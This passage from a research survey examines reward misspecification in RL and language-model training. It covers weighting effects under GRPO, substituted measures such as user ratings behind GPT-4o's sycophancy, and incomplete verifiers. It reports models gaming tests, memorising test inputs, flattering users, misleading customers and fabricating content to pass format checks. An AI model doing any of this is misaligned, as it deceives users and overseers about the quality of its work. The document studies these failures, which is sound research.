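For each sweep, the next table gives the largest improvement from one coefficient to the next higher one, and that improvement as a share of the gap between the sweep's worst and best medians. In each case the coefficient rose by a factor of 2 or 2.5.

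| Environment | Penalty | Largest single improvement (thousands) | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | State-action χ² | −54.4 to −1.35 | 91% |
| Glucose | State-action χ² | −93.3 to −55.2 | 33% |
| Glucose | State-action KL | −364.3 to −181.6 | 33% |
| Glucose | Action χ² | −580.7 to −94.2 | 96% |

The type of misspecification can't explain on its own whether a proxy fails suddenly or gradually, since two ontological proxies gave opposite results under the same penalty. The environment and proxy can't explain it either, since glucose changed gradually under the state-action penalties but jumped under an action penalty (last row).

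Laidlaw and colleagues explain why action penalties work poorly for glucose. An agent can give slightly less insulin each time, which barely changes its choices, but the shortfalls add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Slightly loosening a limit on actions may therefore allow very different outcomes. This can't fully explain the jump, because under an action penalty based on KL divergence, the glucose results passed through −460, −270 and −155 before reaching −84.

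The spread between the five runs at each coefficient also helps distinguish sudden from gradual failure. Where the traffic median reached −1.35, the standard deviation was 30. Three runs near −1.35 and two near −57 would produce about that figure, so the agents had probably split between merging and stopping. For glucose, the standard deviation was only 5.9 where the median was −127, so all five agents were evidently doing moderately badly, as expected when performance degrades gradually.

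In the pandemic environment, the state-action KL sweep also jumps, from −29.4 to −11.9. The runs just before the jump had a standard deviation of 25, and the medians at weaker penalties rise and fall without a clear pattern, so the evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker there.

### How to call a transition

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues identified phase transitions by marking drops that looked sudden on a plot of reward against network size, without a statistical criterion. They then examined how the policies behaved on either side of each drop. An experimenter would need more networks to make the same claim more firmly.

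Distinguishing a sudden drop from a gradual decline requires testing more network sizes around the drop. Suppose the true reward falls by 60 between networks of 10,000 and 40,000 parameters. Training a network of 20,000 parameters will usually split a gradual decline into two smaller falls, whereas almost all of a sudden drop will still occur either between 10,000 and 20,000 or between 20,000 and 40,000. Repeating this a few times locates the threshold with less training than testing evenly spaced sizes.

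Each model size also needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting values and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a single run can be. The researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful models rose gradually. Depending on which seed they followed across sizes, the researchers could find either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough.

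The first successes came at sizes well below the one where most models succeeded. If exploits spread the same way, a few small networks will find one before most do, and an experiment with enough seeds would give some warning. Pan and colleagues wrote that phase transitions come with little warning, but their detection benchmark had at most 23 policies per proxy across all sizes, so the benchmark could easily have missed rare early cases. If one network in five finds the exploit at a given size, the chance that every network tested misses it is about a third with five networks and below 5 percent with fourteen.

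Plotting every network separately helps to distinguish three patterns, two of which have the same average:

| Individual networks | Average true reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all switch at the same size | Falls sharply | Phase transition at a definite size |
| Each does well or badly, and more do badly as size grows | Falls gradually | Sudden for each network, gradual in probability |
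| All get slightly worse together | Falls gradually | Gradual degradation |

To test formally whether results form two groups, Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest distribution with a single peak. Each of these comparisons had 80 runs. With only five or ten runs, the test will often miss a real split, so researchers have to rely more on the plot and the agents' behaviour.

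A sudden failure should not be an artifact of how the true reward is scored. Suppose the reward is given only when a car arrives within 60 seconds, and average trips lengthen steadily from 55 to 65 seconds as networks grow. The reward would collapse even though the driving had changed only slightly. Recording trip times would show that the change was gradual, as would measuring a behaviour directly in other cases, such as the share of ramp cars that merge or the daily dose of insulin.

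Finally, the experimenter should vary optimization power in more than one way. Training time is an easy second variable to test, but the results should be plotted separately for each seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that language models can acquire an ability suddenly and at random points in training, so averaging over seeds would hide the sudden change. If the true reward jumps with network size but declines slowly with training time, the experimenter should claim a transition only for network size. A transition can depend on the conditions tested, as with the glucose agents, which showed a jump under one penalty but not under others.

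## Wrong weights and substituted measures in language-model training

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a response among the company's considerations, and explains that which reward signals are used, and how they are weighted, shapes the model's behaviour. Where developers add up explicit terms like these, misweighting means the same as it does in traffic control. But in practice a term's weight is a poor guide to its influence on training, and most of the terms are substitutes for what the developers want.

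### More weight, lower scores

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment close to pure misweighting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowcharts. The reward combined three scores, each between 0 and 1. The syntactic score checked 16 rules, such as whether the diagram had a start and an end. The pragmatic score used 15 measures of size and complexity to estimate how easily a person could follow the diagram. The semantic score compared the diagram with a reference diagram. An output that didn't convert into a valid diagram received a reward of −1.

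One version of the reward weighted the three scores equally. Three others gave one score a weight of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each. These three are misweighted if the designer values the scores equally. The models had learned from example diagrams before they were trained with these rewards. After the reward training, each model drew one diagram for each of 105 new descriptions.

A misweighted reward would normally raise the emphasised score at the expense of the others, but in five of the six runs the emphasised score fell. The last two columns of the table show how much of the 3:1:1 reward each model earned, including the model trained on equal weights. They are calculated from the published averages, with invalid diagrams counted as −1.

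| Model and emphasis | Emphasised score, equal weights | Emphasised score, 3:1:1 | Valid diagrams, 3:1:1 | 3:1:1 reward earned after equal weights | 3:1:1 reward earned after 3:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, syntactic | 0.926 | 0.662 | 82 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Llama, pragmatic | 0.934 | 0.813 | 82 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Llama, semantic | 0.594 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.68 | −0.40 |
| Qwen, syntactic | 0.888 | 0.881 | 99 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
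| Qwen, pragmatic | 0.923 | 0.946 | 102 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, semantic | 0.567 | 0.548 | 92 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Reward hacking requires a gain in proxy reward, and the Llama runs don't show one relative to equal weights. The model trained to favour syntax earned 0.32 on its own reward, while the model trained on equal weights would have earned 0.81 on that same reward. Training had failed to optimize the reward, which is a different problem from optimizing a bad one. Only the Qwen model trained to favour pragmatics fits the expected pattern. Its pragmatic score rose slightly, while its syntactic score fell from 0.888 to 0.812.

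When the reward emphasized syntax, Llama settled into producing similar, rule-breaking diagrams whatever the description. Rombach and colleagues call this policy collapse. Their explanation is that training compares four diagrams for each description, so if the reward depends mainly on a score that hardly differs among the four, the comparison is mostly noise.

Other runs suggest that the weights were not the only cause. Without prior training on example diagrams, Llama got almost the same syntactic score with equal weights, 0.664. Emphasising syntax from that starting point gave a higher score, 0.769, though only 26 diagrams were valid. Two Llama runs with mathematically identical rewards ended 0.059 apart on syntax, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the drop of 0.264 is much harder to attribute to it. Rombach and colleagues tried no weights between 1:1:1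 and 3:1:1, so their results can't show whether quality falls suddenly or gradually as the weights become more unequal.

### What a weight is worth during training

Many language-model developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several responses to the same prompt and compares them. Rombach and colleagues used a close relative. Both algorithms convert each response's total reward r into an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that response:

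A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation can cancel a weight. Suppose the reward is w₁ for a correct answer plus w₂ for a short one, and the model gets a hard problem wrong in all four attempts. Two attempts are short and earn w₂, and the other two earn nothing. The mean and the standard deviation are both w₂/2, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether w₂ is 1 or 0.01.

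In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that weights had surprisingly little effect in one such experiment. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the GRPO training algorithm and equal weights, the share of answers over the limit on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 85.6 to 2.1 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 55.4 to 50.2 percent, so a developer who puts accuracy first would call the reward misweighted.

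Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can solve harder problems. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness later partly recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

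Larger changes in a weight can also make no difference to the outcome. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), an agent earned an extra reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. Changing that reward's coefficient tenfold had no consistent effect on the reward's size after normalization, and every run collapsed. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a main reward combined with a lower-weighted auxiliary one. It concludes that when training mixes different kinds of prompt, there may be no positive auxiliary weight that is safe for all of them. In its experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward began to dominate but not the final result of training.

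When several terms vary within a group, their spread matters as well as their weights, as it did in the pandemic reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage. For unrelated rewards and large groups, adding weights to their formula gives

influence of term i = wᵢσᵢ / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of term i. If two terms have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their influences are about 0.20 and 0.98. Training then mostly ignores the first term.

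The spread also changes as the model learns. A pass-or-fail reward with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the responses pass. The next table applies this formula to an invented run with equal weights on correctness and brevity.

| Stage | Correct | Short enough | σ, correctness | σ, brevity | Influence of correctness relative to brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
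| Early | 10% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Late | 50% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |

Brevity has more influence early on, when the model is still learning to be brief, and very little once almost every answer is short. The effective balance between the two goals shifts about eightfold, even though the developer has changed nothing.

Liu and colleagues' own method normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which stops a reward from dominating because of its scale. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that this is still implicit weighting. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation gives it more weight when it varies little, so a reward the model has already mastered can keep a large share of the update. In an example from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), separate normalization turns random fluctuations of ±0.05 into ±1.41, comparable with the signal from a reward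 the model is still learning.

He and colleagues shift weight towards rewards whose standard deviation is large relative to their mean. On a tool-calling benchmark, this correction for saturation raised accuracy by only about 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The model also mastered the two rewards in a different order than in the mathematics experiment. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, before the model had learned the required format, so the quality a developer cares about most isn't always the slowest to improve.

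Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compare fixed and changing weights in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The figures below are averages over the saved models with the best trade-offs in each GRPO run.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Accuracy | Response length in tokens | Clarity |
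|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| About a third each | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

Doubling the weight on accuracy barely changed accuracy. In the last run, Lu and colleagues raised the weight of a goal if it still had a strong effect on the model or if progress on it helped the other goals. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, lower than in any of the fixed-weight runs, yet the responses were the shortest of any run. But changing the weights can't remove a real conflict between goals. With two other models, they consistently found that shorter responses were less accurate, and their method helped little.

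An experimenter who builds a misweighted language-model reward should therefore record the nominal weights and, throughout training, how much each term varies within a group. The previous section's limit on the harm from a small weight error applies to the best policy for a reward, but normalized training may settle on a different policy, as it did for Llama.

### Rewarding good habits

A search agent described by Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, shows a clearer conflict between the training reward and the intended goal. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter language model that answered questions by searching for information. Verma first rewarded only the answer, and the agent's performance levelled off below that of a smaller published system. He then added terms to encourage better searching:

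R = F1 + a·grounding − b·cost − c·redundancy − d·invalid actions

F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. Grounding compares the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. The three penalties apply to making many searches, repeating queries and sending badly formed commands.

The agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference about 26.8 percent of the time after 500 steps but only 19.9 percent after 1,000, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. The grounding score was about 88 percent, and the agent made only about one search per question. At step 1,302 training collapsed, and outputs ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

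Accuracy had thus fallen by about a quarter well before the sudden collapse. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether that earlier fall was steep or gradual.

The type of misspecification depends on why Verma wanted the extra behaviour. If he valued grounded answers and few searches for themselves, the reward was misweighted. If they mattered only as a means to correct answers, they were added terms, like the shaping rewards in autonomous driving. He wanted grounding mainly because an agent that relies on evidence should cope better with facts it hasn't memorised, so grounding looks like an added term. The search penalty is less clear, because searches can take time or money.

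Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, because each term in a sum adds to the reward even when the answer is wrong. This is too strong as a claim about how the reward ranks policies. If the extra terms together can change the total by at most 0.05, an agent never gains by giving up more than 0.05 of F1. But it is more convincing as a claim about training. When all the attempts at a question have the same F1, the extra terms alone determine the direction of the update, even if their weights are small.

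His solution was to multiply the extra terms by a gate that depends on F1:

R = F1 + g(F1) × (extra terms), where g(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1, so an agent with a completely wrong answer earns nothing for good search habits. Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. In his later comparisons, an agent trained on the plain sum did worse but didn't collapse, while one trained on F1 alone collapsed and made far too many searches. The extra terms evidently helped as well as harmed, and the plain sum can't have been the only cause of the first collapse.

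Liu and colleagues used a stricter version of the same idea, giving the length reward only to correct answers. AIME accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under their own method. But more answers exceeded the limit, 29.2 percent under GRPO and 12.3 percent under their method. The weights also became more useful, since reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers.

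This repair is hard to place among the three types. A developer who values brevity only in correct answers wants the term 1_Dφ, where φ is brevity and D is the set of correct answers. The original reward counted φ in every answer. This is the reverse of a scope error, in which the reward covers too few cases.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

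The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledges that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. The weakened primary signal is a weighting problem, while the ratings are a substituted measure to the extent that they measure approval instead of benefit to the user.

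An invented example shows how the two errors can combine. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.7 higher on user ratings. If the primary reward has a weight of 1, flattery loses by 0.02 when ratings have a weight of 0.4 and wins by 0.05 when they have a weight of 0.5. If the ratings didn't favour flattery, it would lose at any weight. A developer could therefore prevent the harm by correcting either the measure or its weight.

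The same reasoning makes GPT-4o a mixed case on the public evidence. OpenAI has published neither the reward weights nor a test of the update without the ratings. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. If OpenAI wanted users' approval for its own sake, as its list of considerations partly suggests, the ratings measured that goal fairly directly and misweighting is the better label. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback in the update, so there may also have been an error of scope.

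The tests before release didn't provide an independent check. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users could do well in both training and testing. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update.

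### When the measure is a substitute

Researchers can separate approval from correctness only by using tasks whose answers they can check, as Wen and colleagues did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Training on human approval made their models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks.

Ichihara and colleagues found a similar separation with automatic measures. They trained three models to translate English into Japanese, using two rewards: BLEURT, which scored accuracy, and jReadability, which estimated how easy the Japanese was to read. They used GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the training, to compare the results with the original models' translations.

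| Model trained with GRPO | Accuracy score, before and after | Readability score, before and after | Judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.90 | 35.6% |

Readability rose and accuracy fell for all three models, but the judge rated only Llama as worse than before. In one example, Llama wrote in English and received a readability score of 0.99. Ichihara and colleagues describe the model as avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually using no Japanese characters. This suggests it reached the exploit in steps, though they don't report how quickly.

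The readability measure was faulty, because it gave a nearly perfect score to text in the wrong language. But Ichihara and colleagues fixed the problem without replacing the measure, by normalizing the two rewards separately so that readability, which varied more, no longer dominated. The judge then preferred the trained Llama 68.8 percent of the time. Rebalancing the terms fixed a failure that involved a substituted measure, so a successful fix doesn't show which type of error caused the failure.

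The flowchart experiment also used a substituted measure. When Rombach and colleagues gave invalid diagrams 0 instead of −1, Qwen began to produce nearly the same small diagram for every description. Its pragmatic score reached 0.964 because the measures of size and complexity favour simple diagrams, even when the described procedure is complicated. The syntactic score settled at 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.002. Under the reward it was trained on, which counts invalid diagrams as 0, this policy averaged about 0.75, slightly less than the average of about 0.76 for the model trained with the penalty.

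Substitution is so common in language-model training that it distinguishes few cases. The next table lists four examples from these studies.

| What the developers want | What the reward measures | What can score well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Readable Japanese | Estimated reading difficulty | English text |
| A diagram people can follow | Size and complexity | The same small diagram for every procedure |
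| An answer based on evidence | Overlap with retrieved passages | A wrong answer that repeats them |
| A response that benefits the user | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Flattery |

A token limit is one of the few terms here that directly measures the intended quantity. In the traffic experiment, labelling the error ontological suggested an easy repair, because the simulator could also measure commute time. A developer training a chat model has no direct measure of whether a response benefits the user, so the label would apply to every available grader. It is more informative to name the behaviour that a grader overrates and to say whether anyone checked for it with a measure the model hadn't trained on.

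## Rewards that check too little in language-model training

Unlike a user's rating, a software test usually measures what the developer wants, which is whether a program gives the right output for a given input. But a test suite covers only some inputs, so a reward based on it has a misspecified scope. A language-model reward can also stop measuring too early, cover only part of the output, or leave out some of the output's effects.

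### Tests that cover only some cases

Suppose a program needs ten behaviours and the training tests cover six of them. A program that handles only those six earns the full proxy reward but 60 percent of the true score. This alone doesn't reverse a ranking, because a complete program also earns the full proxy reward. A reversal needs a third program:

| Program | Tested behaviours handled | Untested behaviours handled | Proxy reward | True score |
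|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 60% |
| B | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 83% | 90% |

If a GRPO group contains only A and B, every program has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. If the group contains two copies of A and two of C, each copy of A gets an advantage of +1 and each copy of C gets −1, so training favours A, the worse program.

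To build such an experiment, a researcher removes some tests from a trusted suite, rewards the model for passing the rest, and scores it on all of them. Comparing it with a second model trained on the full suite shows the effect of removing the tests. The two rewards differ only in scope, unlike the true reward and the scope proxy in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment. Researchers should state which tests the true score includes, because this changes the size of the gap. Program A's gap is 40 points if the score covers all ten behaviours, but 100 points if it covers only the four untested ones.

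*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares an incomplete verifier with a stricter one on a rule-learning task. The model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The incomplete verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The stricter verifier gives every train and car a new name and checks again, so a list of names fails while a real rule still passes.

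Two copies of Olmo-3-7B were trained for about 500 steps each, one with each verifier. In the run trained with the incomplete verifier, the two verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250, then diverged sharply. The incomplete verifier's score kept climbing while the stricter verifier's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. With only one run per verifier, it isn't clear whether other runs would diverge at the same point.

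In that experiment, the true score stopped improving but did not fall. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more serious outcome in a language model, where correctness fell while the verifier's reward rose. An audit-based correction reversed the trend.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these tasks to each of several existing models. GPT-5 used the shortcut 4 times, while GPT-5-nano, a much smaller and weaker model, used it 368 times. Olmo-3-32B never used it, but a version with longer reinforcement learning used it 13 times. When GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to more than 80. Three settings are too few to show whether shortcut use rises gradually with effort or jumps at a certain level. Across all models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks and only 40 from the easier half, which suggests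 that models fall back on listing names when they can't find the rule.

### Ordinary test suites

Rewarding a model for passing incomplete tests can do almost no measurable harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang rewarded some models for passing these original tests and others for passing the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Training lasted 400 steps, with five seeds for each reward. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points.

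The original tests rewarded some programs that the extra tests rejected. These made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, with no sudden or gradual increase. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise. These results don't rule out growth in larger models or during much longer training.

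Training teaches a model to write more wrong programs only if those programs score higher than others. A right program and a wrong one that both pass get the same advantage. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training favoured the wrong code in those groups. But these wrong programs had little in common. On the task that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 were different. Listing train names, by contrast, is one trick that works on every task, which may be why Helff and colleagues' model learned it and Zhang's models learned nothing similar.

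Zhang could also predict where the reward would go wrong. He sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends fuzzing the verifier first, which means feeding it many generated inputs to find wrong outputs that it accepts.

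The number of errors a verifier makes poorly predicts how much they harm training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect verifier for sums of decimal numbers, added one flaw at a time, and trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with each version.

| Flaw in the verifier | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Makes random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
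| Rejects right answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Rises, then levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to near zero |

The last two flaws are scope errors in a fairly literal sense, because including a certain word exempts an answer from checking. A model can put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution without harming it. With "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. With the flaw that accepted near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly all answers earned the same reward and the models had little left to learn from.

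In another comparison, a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the second verifier had a higher error rate. "Collapse" here means that the true reward eventually falls during training, usually to a very low level. The fall need not be abrupt, so these labels aren't evidence of phase transitions.

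### Scope error or failure to generalize?

A program can pass the training tests and fail others for reasons other than a bad reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. A database might pass separate tests for joining and grouping tables but fail a query that does both. The agents repeatedly revised their code against the visible tests, while the models' weights stayed fixed.

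Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search method. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger for bigger programs and weaker models. More search didn't reliably close it, and for Codex and Claude Code the typical gap grew in the later steps. These trends combine many runs, so they can't show whether individual programs went wrong suddenly.

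Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because the written specification already requires the combined features. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, reject this inference because ordinary mistakes and incomplete generalization produce the same pattern of results. Their objection applies here, since weaker models would have larger gaps even if every agent were honestly trying to build the whole system. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs, which is hard to describe as an honest mistake.

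The two explanations differ in whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour. If a model writes a sorting program that fails on empty lists, and the program earns full reward during training because the tests contain no empty list, the reward is at fault. If the tests do include empty lists, and the model learns to handle them in sorting tasks but later fails to handle them in a searching task it never trained on, the mistake is a failure to generalize, because no reward ever favoured it.

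Zhang's experiment passes this test for a scope error. An audit confirmed mistakes in about 48 percent of the 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. But the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and their share did not grow. A reward can therefore be wrong without having caused the behaviour that earns it. To show that the reward caused the behaviour, an experimenter also needs to find that it became more common than in the untrained model, or than in a model trained with the fuller check. Helff and colleagues' controlled runs meet this standard, but their counts for GPT-5 do not, because people outside OpenAI can't see which answers its training rewarded. *SpecBench* had no training to inspect, though one can still ask whether the search kept a faulty program because it scored well.

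Some cases involve both a faulty reward and generalization. Khalifa and colleagues showed models a few examples of cheating, then trained them on an arithmetic puzzle where tampering with the files could earn reward. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. Among the programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model flagged for copying test values or returning fixed answers rose from 4 to 41 percent. The training had never rewarded that trick on those tasks, so the model had generalized from behaviour that the faulty reward encouraged on the puzzle.

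### Feedback before the consequences are known

A reward can also cover only a limited period. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers choosing among three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer has to ask. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet their requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

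A larger language model played both the customer and the evaluator. One version of the reward used the ratings the evaluator gave at the end of the conversation. The other used ratings it gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television had the required resolution.

Trained on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71 percent of customers must have made one and would have been better off buying nothing. Utility fell steadily over training. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With later ratings, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but average utility was 0.18. The study used two models of similar size, so it couldn't test how the failure depends on model size.

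Liang and colleagues then tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two rows of ratings come close to isolating the effect of scope, because the same people used the same scale and only their knowledge of the outcome changed. A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the chatbots were equally good. Waiting longer corrects the timing of the rating, but a rating is still an imperfect substitute for utility.

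Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on this kind of error. If each step's reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, then counting only N steps after the first changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the full difference between two policies can be at most 10. The error can be as large as 9 if the evaluator sees only the first step, about 3.1 with ten more steps, and less than 0.05 with fifty. Unlike an unmonitored street where delays can grow without limit, an unmonitored future does limited harm if later rewards are bounded and discounted. A designer who cares equally about all future steps has no such protection.

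Simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate to help. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot gains nothing by misleading the evaluator about an outcome that the simulation determines separately. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

### Grading only part of the output

Mathematics rewards usually check the final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid argument and a fabricated one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. How to classify this depends on what the designer wants. If only the answer matters, the reward isn't misspecified. If the true reward counts errors in every line, checking only the last line is a scope error. If the designer wants the written reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer, even checking every line would measure something else, so the error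 is ontological.

In a simpler case, the reward checks an answer's format but not its content. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of tasks in which one file was empty. According to the prompt, the grading code would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, then invented a summary of the missing article.

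This was one of eight settings in which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In four pairs of models, the average rate of exploitation rose by 32 to 170 percent. Part of that increase reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness to exploit a weak check, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to try. The eight settings also include rewards that contradict the instructions, so the average doesn't measure scope errors alone. With only two measurements per pair, the researchers can't tell whether the rise was sudden, and they leave that question to later work.

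### Effects outside the task

An agent can finish its task while damaging something the reward doesn't count. Çağatan and Zhao tested this with a text version of Sokoban, in which the agent has to push a box to reach its goal. The hidden reward penalises pushes that can't be undone, but the visible reward does not.

Their version of the tomato-watering task looks similar, but it is a case of a substituted measure because the sensor gives false readings. The sensor already covers every tomato, so extending its coverage wouldn't help.

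| Model | Sokoban, visible and hidden reward | Tomatoes, visible and hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4, 28.5 | 10.7, 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2, 34.8 | 13.3, 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4, 34.1 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3, 22.8 | 7.8, 3.8 |

All four models caused some unmeasured damage in Sokoban, but one showed no gap with the false sensor. Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on either task, so these results don't show whether failure develops suddenly or gradually over training. The prompts also left out the purpose of each task, so a model might make irreversible pushes because it had never been told to avoid them. In a boat-racing task, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0, so missing information explained much of that failure.

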